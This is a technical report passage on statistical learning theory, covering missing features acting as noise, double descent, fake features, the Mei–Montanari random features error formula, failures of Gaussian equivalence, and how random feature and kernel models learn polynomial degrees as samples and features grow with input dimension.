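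Below 100 samples, each new sample lets the fit learn $\beta$ along one more direction, which reduces the bias by 0.04. It also adds a noisy label that the ridgeless fit has to match exactly, which increases the variance. With few samples, the fit can spread the adjustment for that label over many spare weights, so the increase is small. At 29 samples the increase is about 0.04, which cancels the reduction in bias. At 50 samples it is 0.08, and it keeps growing as the spare weights run out.

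Near $p=n$, the training inputs barely vary along some directions, so matching even a small disturbance along one of them takes a very large weight. *Estimation under Model Misspecification with Fake Features* explains the resulting peak in error through the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$, which measure this variation. Most of the nonzero eigenvalues are above $(\sqrt n-\sqrt p)^2$. With 100 features, that bound is 17 for 200 samples but only 0.24 for 110.

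A formula from Montanari's (2025) lecture *Overparametrized models* gives another way to derive this error. In effect, the noise in the labels and the errors in all the other weights both disturb the estimate of each weight. Let $E$ be the total squared error of the weights. With $p<n$, each of the $p$ weights has an average squared error of $(V+E)/n$, so $E=\gamma(V+E)$, which again gives $E=\gamma V/(1-\gamma)$. At 200 samples in the worked case, $E=2$, so the fit's own errors disturb each weight as much as the effective noise does. At $\gamma=1$ the equation becomes $E=V+E$, which has no finite solution.

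If the effective noise is at least as large as the signal the model can express, the local minimum disappears. Adding data then raises the error all the way to the threshold, and the ridgeless fit does worse than predicting zero for every $n<p$. For example, with a captured share of 0.5, the model can express 2.5 units of signal, while the effective noise is 3.5.

The peak can occur without missing features. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, call it "peaking", trace the first observation to 1989, and note that it can occur when the model is well specified. Missing features can also produce the peak without any label noise. With $\sigma^2=0$, the error in the worked case is still unbounded at 100 samples because the misspecification variance diverges.

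Loog and Viering distinguish peaking from "dipping", where the error reaches its minimum at a finite sample size, then rises and never returns to it. Dipping requires both a misspecified model and a mismatch between the training loss and the test measure, as when a classifier trained on squared error is judged by its number of mistakes. In one example from their survey, a family of linear classifiers converges to the worst possible one as data accumulate. The worked case uses squared error for both training and testing, so its error converges to the irreducible bias, the lowest error any weights can reach.

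### When the best model has more features than samples

So far the features were fixed while the sample grew, but in practice people more often have a fixed sample and choose how many features to use. Adding features then raises $\kappa$, which lowers both the irreducible bias and the effective noise. *Free Dynamics of Feature Learning Processes* (2022) suggests that this drop in effective noise may sometimes cause double descent, in which test error falls, rises to a peak near $p=n$, and falls again.

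The formula gives a simple test for models with $p<n$. Their error is $\big((1-\kappa)S+\sigma^2\gamma\big)/(1-\gamma)$. This is less than $S$, the error of predicting zero for every input, only if

$$\kappa>\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{S}\Big)\frac pn .$$

With a signal of 5 and noise of 1, a model with half as many features as samples has to capture more than 60% of the signal to have lower error than always predicting zero.

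Hastie and colleagues study a case in which the missing share shrinks with the number of features as $1-\kappa=(1+\gamma)^{-a}$. A larger $a$ means that the first features capture more of the signal. Because $\kappa\le a\gamma$, no model with $p<n$ passes the test if $a\le 1+\sigma^2/S$, which is 1.2 here. If the signal exceeds the noise, some model with $p>n$ still beats predicting zero, so the best model has more features than samples.

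| Exponent $a$ | Best $p/n$ below 1 | Its error | Best $p/n$ above 1 | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (no features) | 5.00 | 5.3 | 4.62 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 4.59 | 2.8 | 4.09 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 3.66 | 2.2 | 3.76 |

These values come from putting signal 5 and noise 1 into the formula. The condition $a\le1.2$ is sufficient but not necessary, since the larger model also has the lower error at $a=2$. At $a=3$ the smaller model has the lower error, because a few features already capture most of the signal. Overparameterisation helps only modestly here. At $a=1$, for example, the best model removes only 8% of the error of predicting zero. The error eventually rises back to 5 as $p/n$ grows. These results are for a fit without a ridge penalty. A well-tuned penalty removes the peak and gives an error at least as low at every $p/n$.

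Belkin and colleagues consider features that are individually weak and that nobody knows how to rank. The target depends on $D$ independent Gaussian features, and the model uses $p$ of them chosen at random, so it captures an average share $p/D$ of the signal. If the sample size $n$ is smaller than $D$, this share is less than $p/n$, and every model with $p<n$ fails the test above. When the signal is more than $D/(D-n-1)$ times the noise, using all $D$ features is best.

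In their example, there are $D=100$ features and $n=40$ samples, the signal is 1 and the noise variance is 0.04. The average error against the noiseless target is 1 with no features, 1.68 with 20 random features and 0.63 with all 100.

If the modeller knows which features matter, using only some of them can give a lower error than using all of them. Belkin and colleagues also study a case where the squared coefficients fall off as $1/j^2$ and features are added in order of importance. The best model has about 14 features and an error of about 0.08, compared with 0.63 when using all the features. The case for using more features than samples is therefore strongest when the modeller cannot tell which features matter.

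Overlapping features can make a large model better still. In Hastie and colleagues' latent-space model, the target depends on $d$ hidden variables, and each observed feature is a noisy measurement of some combination of them. Adding features averages out the measurement noise. When the measurements cover the hidden variables evenly and each has as much signal as noise, the missing share is $d/(p+d)$. With 20 hidden variables, it is one half for 20 features and 1% for about 2,000. Beyond $p=n$, the test error keeps falling as features are added, rather than rising back towards the error of predicting zero, because the signal lies along a few directions in which the features vary strongly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent with a simpler construction, in which each feature is the label plus random noise.

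### Features that play no part in the target

A real feature list usually includes some useless, or "fake", features and lacks some useful ones. *Estimation under Model Misspecification with Fake Features* derives the error for this case when all the features are independent and Gaussian. The formula is the same as without fake features, except that $p$ counts both real and fake features. Fake features don't change the captured share or the effective noise. They affect the error only by moving the model towards or away from the interpolation threshold.

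In the worked case with 200 samples and 100 real features, adding 50 fake features raises the error from 3.0 to 7.1 because it increases $p/n$ from 0.5 to 0.75. With 100 samples, the 100 real features are at the threshold, $p/n = 1$, and adding 400 fake ones lowers the average error from infinity to 4.7. Of this, 1 is irreducible bias, about 2.8 comes from errors in the weights of the real features, and about 0.9 comes from weight on the fake ones.

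Fake features act much like a ridge penalty. They give the fit more ways to match the training labels with small weights, so no direction needs a very large one. *Regularization Trade-offs with Fake Features*, the 2023 follow-up, tests this in simulations with 200 samples, 100 real features and 100 missing ones. With little or no ridge penalty, error was lowest with more than 1,000 fake features, but with a large enough penalty, fake features only increased the error.

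This benefit is smaller than it looks, because as the number of fake features goes to infinity, they absorb all the weight and the model predicts zero everywhere. Infinitely many fake features beat none only when the original fit was worse than predicting zero. This was true in the simulation, where the effective noise was 200 and the signal in the real features was only 100. By the formula, the ridgeless fit without fake features has an error of about 302, and adding fake features lowers it towards 200, the error of predicting zero.

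With real data, nobody can sort the features into real, fake and missing. The same researchers predicted the level of a toxin in the blood of 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes, training on 54 rats at a time and averaging over 1,000 random splits. With a small penalty, the error peaked when the model used about 54 genes and was lowest when it used far more genes than there were rats. The curve has the predicted shape, but we cannot tell from it how much of the fall in error came from genes that matter and how much from useless genes acting as a penalty.

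### When the missing part behaves like noise

The formula treats the missing part as noise, although it may be a fixed function of the input. Whether this substitution is exact depends on how that function relates to the model's features.

Treating the missing features as noise is exact when they are independent of the included ones. Each training point then has an independent value of $w^\top\theta$, which affects the regression as random noise would, even though a fixed rule produced it. The treatment is also exact when the included and missing features are correlated but jointly Gaussian, as in the earlier example $y=x+w$.

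Often, though, the missing part is a function of the same input that the features use, such as the curvature that a straight line cannot fit. Its size can then depend on the features' values, even though it is uncorrelated with them. Buja and colleagues show that the missing part makes the fitted weights vary from sample to sample even when the labels have no noise, and that this variation can be larger or smaller than independent noise would cause.

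Fitting a straight line to the earlier target $x+\tfrac12(x^2-1)$ with a standard normal input leaves $r(x)=\tfrac12(x^2-1)$, which has variance 0.5. In large samples, independent noise of that variance would give an estimation error of about $1/n$, but the actual error is about $3/n$. The leftover is largest at extreme inputs, which have the most influence on the slope. The slope's variance is therefore five times what it would be with independent noise, while the intercept's variance is the same.

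The mismatch can go the other way. Let $x$ be $-1$ or $1$ with probability $q/2$ each and 0 otherwise, and fit a line to the target $x^2$. The slope's true variance is $(1-q)/q$ times the variance under the noise analogy. This ratio is 4 for $q=0.2$, one quarter for $q=0.8$, and exactly 1 for $q=0.5$, although the line's errors are just as systematic. Buja and colleagues prove that the ratio can take any value from zero to infinity.

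They also compare the two ways of calculating uncertainty on data about homelessness in 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. The usual standard errors assume that the linear model is correct and that the noise has constant variance. The "sandwich" standard errors make neither assumption, and for the six regressors they were 0.58 to 1.84 times as large as the usual ones. For the share of industrial property, the ratio of estimate to standard error fell from 2.8 to 1.5, so the result would no longer be statistically significant. Noise whose variance differs between tracts can cause the same discrepancies, so the data do not show how much of the difference is due to missing features.

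Treating missing features as independent noise works much better for predicting test error in high dimensions. Suppose the input has $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, the model's features are a constant and all $d$ coordinates, and the target contains a missing term proportional to $x_1^2-1$. In large samples, the estimation error is proportional to $d+5$, against $d+1$ for independent noise of the same variance. It is three times as large when $d=1$, but only 4% larger when $d=100$. The slope on $x_1$ still has five times the variance that the noise formula gives, but it is only one of a hundred slopes and adds little to the total error. The formula can therefore predict test error well while giving a badly wrong standard error for a single coefficient.

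So zero correlation does not make the missing part equivalent to noise, but in high dimensions the missing part can affect the test error almost as noise would. Theorists call the broader idea universality, meaning that replacing the data with Gaussian data of the same covariance leaves the error unchanged. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) shows that for squared loss this can hold even when the model's individual predictions are not normally distributed, and describes conditions under which it fails.

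Belkin and colleagues' second model has no noise. The target is a sum of $D$ waves on a circle, the model uses a random subset of them, and the missing part is a fixed function of position. The error still diverges near $p=n$ and falls beyond it. This supports the noise analogy for the peak, but it does not show that the larger models learn anything. The waves have random coefficients of equal variance, so the target's values at different grid points are uncorrelated. A fit with all $D$ waves therefore matches the sampled points and predicts zero at the other grid points.

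*More Than a Toy* (2022) shows that, when features outnumber samples ($p>n$), a noiseless problem with a complicated target can also behave almost exactly like a problem with label noise or missing features. The same noiseless problem gives this close match at every value of the ridge penalty. The model's features can express its target exactly, but only with very large weights. So when $p>n$, one cannot tell from a ridge fit's behaviour on one dataset whether features are missing, labels are noisy or the target is merely hard to express.

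## How large is the error of random features when samples, features and input dimension are comparable?

The formula for independent features takes the captured share $\kappa$ as given. In a random feature model, $\kappa$ depends on the activation function, the number of features and the target. Mei and Montanari calculated the test error when $n$, $p$ and $d$ grow in fixed proportion. In that limit the model can learn only the linear part of the target, and it cannot learn all of that part with a limited number of features.

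### The limiting formula

The inputs $x$ are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, so each coordinate has variance 1 and no direction is special. The frozen weights $\theta_j$ come from the same sphere, and the features are $\sigma(\theta_j^\top x/\sqrt d)$. The target splits into a constant, a linear part and a nonlinear remainder:

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1^\top x+f_{\rm NL}(x).$$

The linear part has power $F_1^2=\|\beta_1\|^2$ and the remainder has variance $F_\star^2$. Since $\sigma$ is the activation here, $\tau^2$ stands for the variance of the label noise. The fit is ridge regression with the penalty $\tfrac pd\lambda\sum_j a_j^2$. As $n$, $p$ and $d$ grow with $n/d$ and $p/d$ fixed, the test error tends to

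$$F_1^2\,B+(\tau^2+F_\star^2)\,V+F_\star^2 .$$

The factors $B$ and $V$ depend on $n/d$, $p/d$, $\lambda$ and the activation, but not on the target. For a linear target, the bias is $F_1^2B$ and the variance is $\tau^2V$, so $B$ is the error per unit of linear power when labels are noise-free, and $V$ is the error added per unit of noise variance. The nonlinear part of the target contributes both irreducible bias and effective noise, which adds to $\tau^2$. Missing features contributed to the error in the same two ways in the formula for independent features.

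### Why the model learns only the linear part

The model can capture little of the nonlinear part because its features span too few dimensions. On the sphere there are $d$ independent linear functions but $d(d+1)/2-1$ independent quadratic ones, or 5,049 when $d=100$. Weighted sums of $p$ features span at most $p$ dimensions. Because the random weights favour no direction, these sums capture on average at most a fraction $p/5{,}049$ of the variance of a purely quadratic function. With 300 features that is 6%. With 3,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is 0.6%, and the fraction keeps shrinking as $d$ grows if $p$ grows only in proportion to $d$. There are even more independent cubic and higher-degree functions, so the model captures even less of them.

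The sample size imposes the same limit, because the ridge solution is a weighted sum of $n$ functions, one for each training point. Even with unlimited features, a model trained on 300 samples in 100 dimensions learns at most about 6% of a quadratic target. Learning the quadratic part requires both $n$ and $p$ to be on the order of $d^2$.

### Replacing the features with Gaussian ones

The activation enters the formula through three constants. With $G$ a standard normal variable, they are

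$$\mu_0=\mathbb{E}\,\sigma(G),\qquad \mu_1=\mathbb{E}\,G\sigma(G),\qquad \mu_\star^2=\mathbb{E}\,\sigma(G)^2-\mu_0^2-\mu_1^2 .$$

They split each feature into a constant, a linear part and a remainder:

$$\sigma\big(\theta_j^\top x/\sqrt d\big)=\mu_0+\mu_1\,\theta_j^\top x/\sqrt d+\mu_\star\, w_j(x).$$

The ReLU activation $\max(u,0)$ has $\mu_0\approx0.40$, $\mu_1=0.5$ and $\mu_\star\approx0.30$, so the linear part has $\zeta^2=\mu_1^2/\mu_\star^2\approx2.75$ times the variance of the remainder. When $\mu_1=0$, as it is for $|u|$ and for the cosines without phases, the features have no linear part, and the model learns only the target's mean in this limit.

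Each remainder $w_j(x)$ is a fixed function of the input with mean 0 and variance 1. Two different remainders are almost uncorrelated, because their correlation depends on the squared overlap of their weight vectors, which is about $1/d$. Mei and Montanari therefore considered a second model that replaces the $w_j(x)$ with independent standard normal variables. They proved that, for a linear target, this model has the same limiting error as the original. This is a case of the universality described earlier, called Gaussian equivalence when the features are nonlinear.

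In the Gaussian model, each feature is a noisy measurement of one random linear combination of the inputs, with signal-to-noise ratio $\zeta^2$. The model has to reconstruct the linear part of the target from $p$ such measurements. A limited number of noisy measurements cannot determine all $d$ coordinates exactly, so part of the linear target also cannot be learned. The latent-space model of Hastie and colleagues works the same way, with hidden variables in place of the inputs.

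### The error without a ridge penalty

Mei and Montanari express $B$ and $V$ as ratios of long polynomials. As $\lambda$ tends to zero, these simplify a great deal. For any ratio $c$, let $u(c)$ be the number between 0 and 1 that solves

$$u\,\big(1+\zeta^2(c-1+u)\big)=1 .$$

With fewer features than samples, $u$ is taken at $c=p/d$, and the test error tends to

$$\big(F_\star^2+uF_1^2\big)+\big(F_\star^2+uF_1^2+\tau^2\big)\frac{p/n}{1-p/n}.$$

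This is the same formula as for independent features, with an irreducible bias of $F_\star^2+uF_1^2$. So $u$ is the share of the linear part that $p$ random features cannot express.

With more features than samples, $u$ is taken at $c=n/d$ instead. The test error tends to

$$E_\infty+\big(F_\star^2+uF_1^2+\tau^2\big)\frac{n}{p-n},\qquad E_\infty=F_\star^2+\frac{u^2F_1^2+q\,(F_\star^2+\tau^2)}{1-q},\qquad q=(1-u)^2\frac dn ,$$

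where $E_\infty$ is the error with unlimited features. These are limits in which $d$ grows first and $\lambda$ shrinks afterwards. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the ridgeless fit itself has the same error, but they did not prove that the order of the two limits is irrelevant.

The table applies the formulas to ReLU features with $d=100$, $n=300$, no label noise, and a target with $F_1^2=1$ and $F_\star^2=0.5$. Always predicting the target's mean would give an error of 1.5.

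| Features $p$ | Linear share out of reach at this $p$ | $F_1^2B$ | $F_\star^2V$ | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 2.18 |
| 300 | 0.14 | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |
| 600 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| 3,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.69 |

The lowest error below the threshold is about 1.40, at roughly 70 features, and the error with unlimited features is half of that. For a large model to have the lowest error in the model with independent features, Hastie and colleagues had to assume how fast the missing share shrinks. In the random features model, the share shrinks because of how the features are constructed. Mei and Montanari present this as the main advantage of their model over plain linear regression.

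The formula also shows why $F_1^2B$ becomes unbounded at $p=n$. In one of Mei and Montanari's simulations, with $n/d=3$, the test error peaks at $p=n$ even though the target is exactly linear and the labels have no noise. At $p=n$ the features miss 14% of the linear part, and the missed part acts as noise in the fit. Mei and Montanari count this error as bias because it exists without label noise, but it is the misspecification variance of the earlier formula.

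### Many samples, many features

As the number of samples grows without limit while $p/d$ stays fixed, the estimation error disappears and the irreducible bias $F_\star^2+uF_1^2$ remains. For ReLU features, the unlearned linear share $u$ is 0.45 with as many features as input dimensions, 0.145 with three times as many and 0.039 with ten times as many. For large $p/d$, $u$ is close to $d/(\zeta^2p)$, so doubling the number of features roughly halves $u$.

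A straight line captures two thirds of the variance of the earlier target $x+\tfrac12(x^2-1)$. When $x$ is one coordinate of a high-dimensional input, ReLU features capture a share of 0.37 at $p=d$, 0.57 at $p=3d$ and 0.64 at $p=10d$. Although the features are nonlinear and any kernel they approach could represent a parabola, in this regime they do no better than a linear model on the raw inputs, and they come close to it only when $p$ is much larger than $d$.

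As the number of features grows with $n/d$ fixed, the unlearned linear share vanishes, but the error settles at $E_\infty$, which is above $F_\star^2$. The formula for this limit is the same as for the error of ridge regression on the $d$ raw inputs, where the fit recovers a share $1-u$ of each coefficient. This shrinkage occurs even though $\lambda$ is zero, because the nonlinear remainders $w_j$ add a nearly constant amount to each training point's similarity with itself, as a ridge penalty would. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularisation. Whether an explicit penalty also helps depends on the signal-to-noise ratio.

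The error falls to $F_\star^2$ only if both $n/d$ and $p/d$ grow large. It falls no further because this limit covers sample sizes and feature counts that exceed any constant multiple of $d$ but stay far below $d^2$.

### Three targets with the same error

Mei and Montanari used three datasets to test the claim that the nonlinear part of the target acts as noise. Each dataset had $n=300$ samples in $d=100$ dimensions. They fitted ReLU features with penalties of $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-3}$, varied the number of features, and averaged 20 runs per setting. The first target was $x_1$, with label noise of variance 0.5. The second was $x_1+\tfrac12(x_1^2-1)$ and the third was $x_1+x_1x_2/\sqrt2$, both without noise. All three had $F_1^2=1$ and $F_\star^2+\tau^2=0.5$.

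The three sets of simulated errors lay close together and followed the predicted curve, including the peak at $p=n$. The comparison works only if the test error in the first dataset includes the noise in the test labels, because error measured against the noiseless target would be 0.5 lower throughout. With the label noise included, the results support the noise analogy.

The theorem assumes that the nonlinear part is a random function, drawn once and used for all samples, but the second and third targets are fixed functions. The simulations suggested that the formula also covers such functions. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, credit several later papers with proofs for ridge regression with arbitrary targets. Some deviation is still possible at $d=100$, because by the dimension count 300 samples could capture up to 6% of the quadratic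 part. This would lower the irreducible bias by at most 0.03.

The assumption about the inputs is more restrictive, since real inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. d'Ascoli, Gabrié and colleagues (2021), in *On the interplay between data structure and loss function in classification problems*, extended the analysis to inputs with blocks of high- and low-variance directions and to any convex loss. Their predictions, derived with the replica method, agreed with simulations at $d=100$. In their main example, a tenth of the directions had ten times the variance of the others. When the labels depended mostly on these high-variance directions, the error dropped with fewer features and reached a lower final value than with inputs that vary equally in all directions. They describe the problem as having an effective dimension close to the number of high-variance directions. The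 numbers of samples and features should then be compared with this effective dimension, because using $d$ can make the problem look harder than it is.

### A teacher and a student with different features

Random features and a linear-plus-nonlinear target are one special case of mismatch. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, solved the case in which the teacher uses any feature map $\varphi_t$ and the student any other feature map $\varphi_s$. The theory describes the pair by three covariance matrices:

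- $\Psi$, the covariance of the teacher's features with each other
- $\Omega$, the covariance of the student's features with each other
- $\Phi$, the covariance of the teacher's features with the student's

If the teacher is a weighted sum of its features with weights $t$, the target's variance is $t^\top\Psi t$ and its covariances with the student's features are $\Phi^\top t$. Inserting these in the projection formula gives

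$$\text{irreducible bias}=t^\top\big(\Psi-\Phi\,\Omega^{-1}\Phi^\top\big)\,t .$$

The matrix in brackets corresponds to $\Sigma_{w|x}$ in the formula of Hastie and colleagues. This matrix is zero if the student can reconstruct every teacher feature. The bias can also be zero when the matrix is nonzero, provided the teacher's weights on the features that the student lacks are zero.

For finite samples, Loureiro and colleagues prove a formula for the training and test error when the two sets of features are jointly Gaussian and their numbers grow in proportion to $n$. It covers any convex loss and requires solving a small system of equations for six numbers. For ridge regression with a linear teacher the system reduces to one unknown. Let $\omega_i$ be the eigenvalues of $\Omega$, and let $a_i^*$ be the student's best weights along the matching directions. With the ridge penalty written as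 at the start of the report, find the number $S$ that satisfies

$$S\Big(1-\frac1n\sum_i r_i\Big)=\lambda,\qquad r_i=\frac{\omega_i}{\omega_i+S}.$$

Each $r_i$ is the share of direction $i$ that the fit recovers. The test error is then

$$\frac{\text{irreducible bias}+\tau^2+\sum_i\omega_i (a_i^*)^2(1-r_i)^2}{1-\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2}-\tau^2 .$$

The numerator is the sum of the irreducible bias (the part of the target that the student cannot express), the label noise, and the signal lost by shrinking the weights. The denominator magnifies this sum, as in Montanari's derivation. With fewer features than samples and no penalty, all $r_i$ equal 1, and the error becomes $(\text{irreducible bias}+\tau^2)/(1-p/n)-\tau^2$. This formula does not contain the eigenvalues, so the errors for correlated, independent and random features differ only through their irreducible bias. With more features than samples,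 or with a penalty, the eigenvalues also affect the error, and the three cases differ in more than their irreducible bias.

### Tests on images

Real image features are not Gaussian, but Loureiro and colleagues conjectured that the Gaussian formula still predicts the errors for a wide class of data and feature maps. They tested this conjecture at several levels of realism.

The most controlled test used artificial images resembling those in CIFAR-10, produced by a generative adversarial network, which turns random noise into realistic pictures. The teacher, a four-layer network trained on the real dataset to about 75% accuracy, labelled them. The student's features came from the first layers of another network, frozen after 0, 5, 50 or 200 passes through its training data. Because the generator can produce as many images as needed, the researchers could estimate the three covariance matrices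 from a million samples. Logistic regression on each set of frozen features gave errors, averaged over 10 runs, that agreed very well with the theory. The untrained layers gave better predictions than the same layers early in training, an odd result that the theory also reproduced.

For ridge regression, the formula can predict the error on a real dataset without a known teacher. Loureiro and colleagues show that it gives the same error for every linear teacher that reproduces all the labels. It uses the labels only through their average square and their average product with each student feature, both of which can be computed from the data. It can therefore predict the error caused by missing features without identifying them.

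This approach accurately predicted the error of ridge regression in telling odd digits from even ones on MNIST. The predictions held for 1,953 random features, for 1,953 features from a fixed image transform, and for the kernel that the random features approximate. They also held on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, with 2,352 features from a network at different stages of training. On both datasets, the theory correctly predicted where the error peaks.

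In these tests, the theory treats the full dataset as if it were the whole population, which works only if the training sample is a small part of it. For the task of separating eights from nines, with 7,000 images in total, the predicted error of a kernel method falls to zero as the sample approaches 7,000, but the actual error levels off. A kernel with enough features can express any labelling of 7,000 images, so the formula's estimates of missing features and noise are both zero. Detecting either would require images outside the dataset.

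The theory's other limit is that it can fail for measures of error besides squared error. It does not correctly predict the share of mistakes when the sign of a ridge prediction is used to classify MNIST digits, although the fitted weights are the same as before. Logistic regression on real CIFAR-10 images also departed from the theory. The squared error of a ridge fit depends on the features almost entirely through their covariances, while the number of mistakes depends on the whole distribution of the predictions, including its tails.

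### When Gaussian equivalence fails

Proofs of Gaussian equivalence now cover much more than the ridge regression studied by Mei and Montanari. In 2023, Hu and Lu proved it for random features with convex losses when $n$, $p$ and $d$ are proportional. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes this result as central to the area. *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features* (2026) lists extensions to classification, to deep random feature models and to some settings where $n$ and $p$ grow faster than $d$.

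Whether the Gaussian prediction holds can depend on the loss function. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* reports a simulation with 50 samples and 30 independent features whose values cluster around two points. The prediction held under squared loss but was off when the training loss included some absolute error.

Wen and colleagues found a different failure, which occurs even if the inputs are Gaussian. It appears when $n$ and $p$ grow as $d^2$, so that the model can learn quadratic functions, and the target depends on only a few directions of the input. They compared two targets in 50 dimensions, fitting ReLU features to 1,250 samples. One was a polynomial in a single projection $g=v_*^\top x$, for a unit vector $v_*$. The other had random coefficients spread over all directions. The equivalent Gaussian model is the same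 for both targets, so it predicts the same error.

The Gaussian prediction was right in every case for the spread-out target. For the single-direction target, it was right only when squared loss was used for both training and testing. It failed when the model was trained with the hinge loss, a standard loss for classifiers, or when test error was measured by counting mistakes.

A quadratic function whose coefficients are spread over all directions is a sum of many small terms, so its values are close to normally distributed. This is not true of a quadratic function of one projection $g$. The variable $(g^2-1)/\sqrt2$ has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard normal variable, but it never falls below $-0.71$ and is positive only 32% of the time. A model that has learned this function makes predictions with the same lopsided distribution. The lopsidedness does not affect the squared error,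 which depends only on means and covariances, but it does affect the number of wrong signs. When $n$ and $p$ are proportional to $d$, the model cannot learn the quadratic part, so its predictions stay close to normal and the problem does not arise.

Wen and colleagues' repair is to keep the few special directions as they are and replace only the rest. For a target that depends on $g$ alone, the features become

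$$\mu_0\mathbf 1+\mu_1 r_1\,g+\mu_2r_2\,\frac{g^2-1}{\sqrt2}+\text{a Gaussian vector independent of } g .$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones, and $\mu_2$ is the quadratic counterpart of $\mu_1$. The vector $r_1$ contains the overlaps between $v_*$ and the features' unit-length weight vectors, and $r_2$ contains the squares of these overlaps. If the target depends on $s$ directions, the repaired model has $s(s+1)/2$ non-Gaussian components, however large $d$ is. The remaining features stay Gaussian, so the standard tools still give exact predictions.

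The repair changes predictions for classifiers. In simulations with 1,125 samples in 50 dimensions and 60 trials per setting, Wen and colleagues measured how often a random feature model could classify all its training points correctly. The repaired model closely predicted the boundary between settings where this was possible and settings where it was not, while the fully Gaussian model put the boundary in the wrong place.

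Their proof covers convex losses and any target of this type, but it assumes that the activation is a polynomial whose linear coefficient $\mu_1$ shrinks slowly as $d$ grows. ReLU does not meet that condition, so the evidence for ReLU comes from agreement in simulations. For ridge regression measured by squared error, the original Gaussian model remains correct in this regime too, even without treating the few directions separately.

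## Does the irreducible bias shrink with many more samples and features?

When $n$ and $p$ grow only in proportion to $d$, random features never learn the nonlinear part of the target. If $n$ and $p$ grow faster than that, the model learns this part one polynomial degree at a time, and the bias falls in steps. However, the model cannot learn any degree that the activation function does not contain, no matter how many samples and features it has.

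### Counting the coefficients

The main theorems again assume inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (2026) gives a reason for this choice: standardised inputs in high dimensions often lie close to a thin spherical shell. On the sphere, any target with finite variance splits into

$$f=f_0+f_1+f_2+f_3+\dots,$$

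where $f_k$ is a polynomial of degree $k$ that is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. For the target $x_1^3$, the linear part is roughly $3x_1$ and the cubic part roughly $x_1^3-3x_1$. Because the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the target.

The number of independent functions of degree $k$ is

$$B(d,k)=\frac{2k+d-2}{k}\binom{k+d-3}{k-1}\approx\frac{d^k}{k!}.$$

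In 100 dimensions, there are 171,600 cubic functions and about 4.4 million of degree 4, in addition to the 5,049 quadratic functions counted earlier. A model with 10,000 features has more weights than there are quadratic functions, but by the same dimension count it captures on average at most $10{,}000/171{,}600$, or about 6%, of the variance of a purely cubic target.

The count proves that a model with fewer than 5,049 random features cannot cover all 5,049 functions in the quadratic part. Even 10,000 features might not be enough, because they might overlap too much.

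### One degree for each power of $d$

Ghorbani and colleagues proved that, in the limit of large $d$, the count gives the right answer. Suppose the sample is unlimited and $p$ lies between $d^{\ell+\delta}$ and $d^{\ell+1-\delta}$ for a whole number $\ell$ and some small $\delta>0$. If the activation contains every degree up to $\ell$, the error tends to

$$\mathbb{E}f_{\ell+1}^2+\mathbb{E}f_{\ell+2}^2+\dots$$

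The random feature model then does exactly as well as regression on all polynomials of degree $\ell$ or less. This holds for each target separately, whereas older bounds covered only the worst target in a class.

Their second pair of theorems swaps the roles of $n$ and $p$. With unlimited features and $n$ between the same two powers of $d$, the test error tends to the same sum. The lower bound follows from the first result because a kernel fit is a weighted sum of $n$ functions, and is therefore a random feature model whose frozen weights are the training inputs. The bound covers every kernel that depends only on the angle between two inputs on the sphere, including those of very wide, barely trained networks of any depth. On the target $x_1^3-3x_1$, none of these methods does better than predicting a constant until the sample size approaches $d^3$.

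The two errors are equal in size, but only the one caused by limited features is irreducible. With $p$ fixed, the sum above is the irreducible bias, which more features can lower but more data cannot. With unlimited features and a limited sample, the irreducible bias is zero because the model can express the whole target, and more data will remove the error.

Neither limit contains a term for misspecification variance or label noise. The unlearned degrees act as noise in the fit, but this noise averages out because $n$ is much larger than the number of fitted coefficients. In practice this can take a large sample. A regression on all polynomials up to degree 2 in 100 dimensions has 5,150 coefficients. By the formula for independent features, its estimation error is still about 11% of the effective noise at 50,000 samples.

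Ghorbani and colleagues also ran simulations in 20 to 100 dimensions. Their target, which has no linear part, was the sum of squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of squares of the other half. Least squares on random features did no better than a constant prediction. *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* (2025) extends the tools behind such results and applies them to a wide class of kernels on the sphere. When $n$ is around $d^q$, kernel regression behaves like a polynomial fit of degree $\lfloor q\rfloor$, which is $q$ rounded down.

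### When samples and features are both limited

Ghorbani and colleagues conjectured that the smaller of $n$ and $p$ determines which degrees the model learns. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, proved this when $n$ and $p$ differ by at least a small power of $d$. For example, with 20,000 samples in 100 dimensions, a model with a million features should do about as well as one with infinitely many, and both should miss the cubic part.

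They illustrated the theorem in 50 dimensions with a noise-free target that depends on a single projection of the input. The target's components of degrees 1 to 4 account for 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of its variance. The last column of the table gives the theory's predicted error as a share of that variance.

| Highest degree learned | Functions of that degree, $d=50$ | Functions of that degree, $d=100$ | Predicted error |
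|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1,274 | 5,049 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 22,050 | 171,600 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 291,550 | 4,416,225 | 0 |

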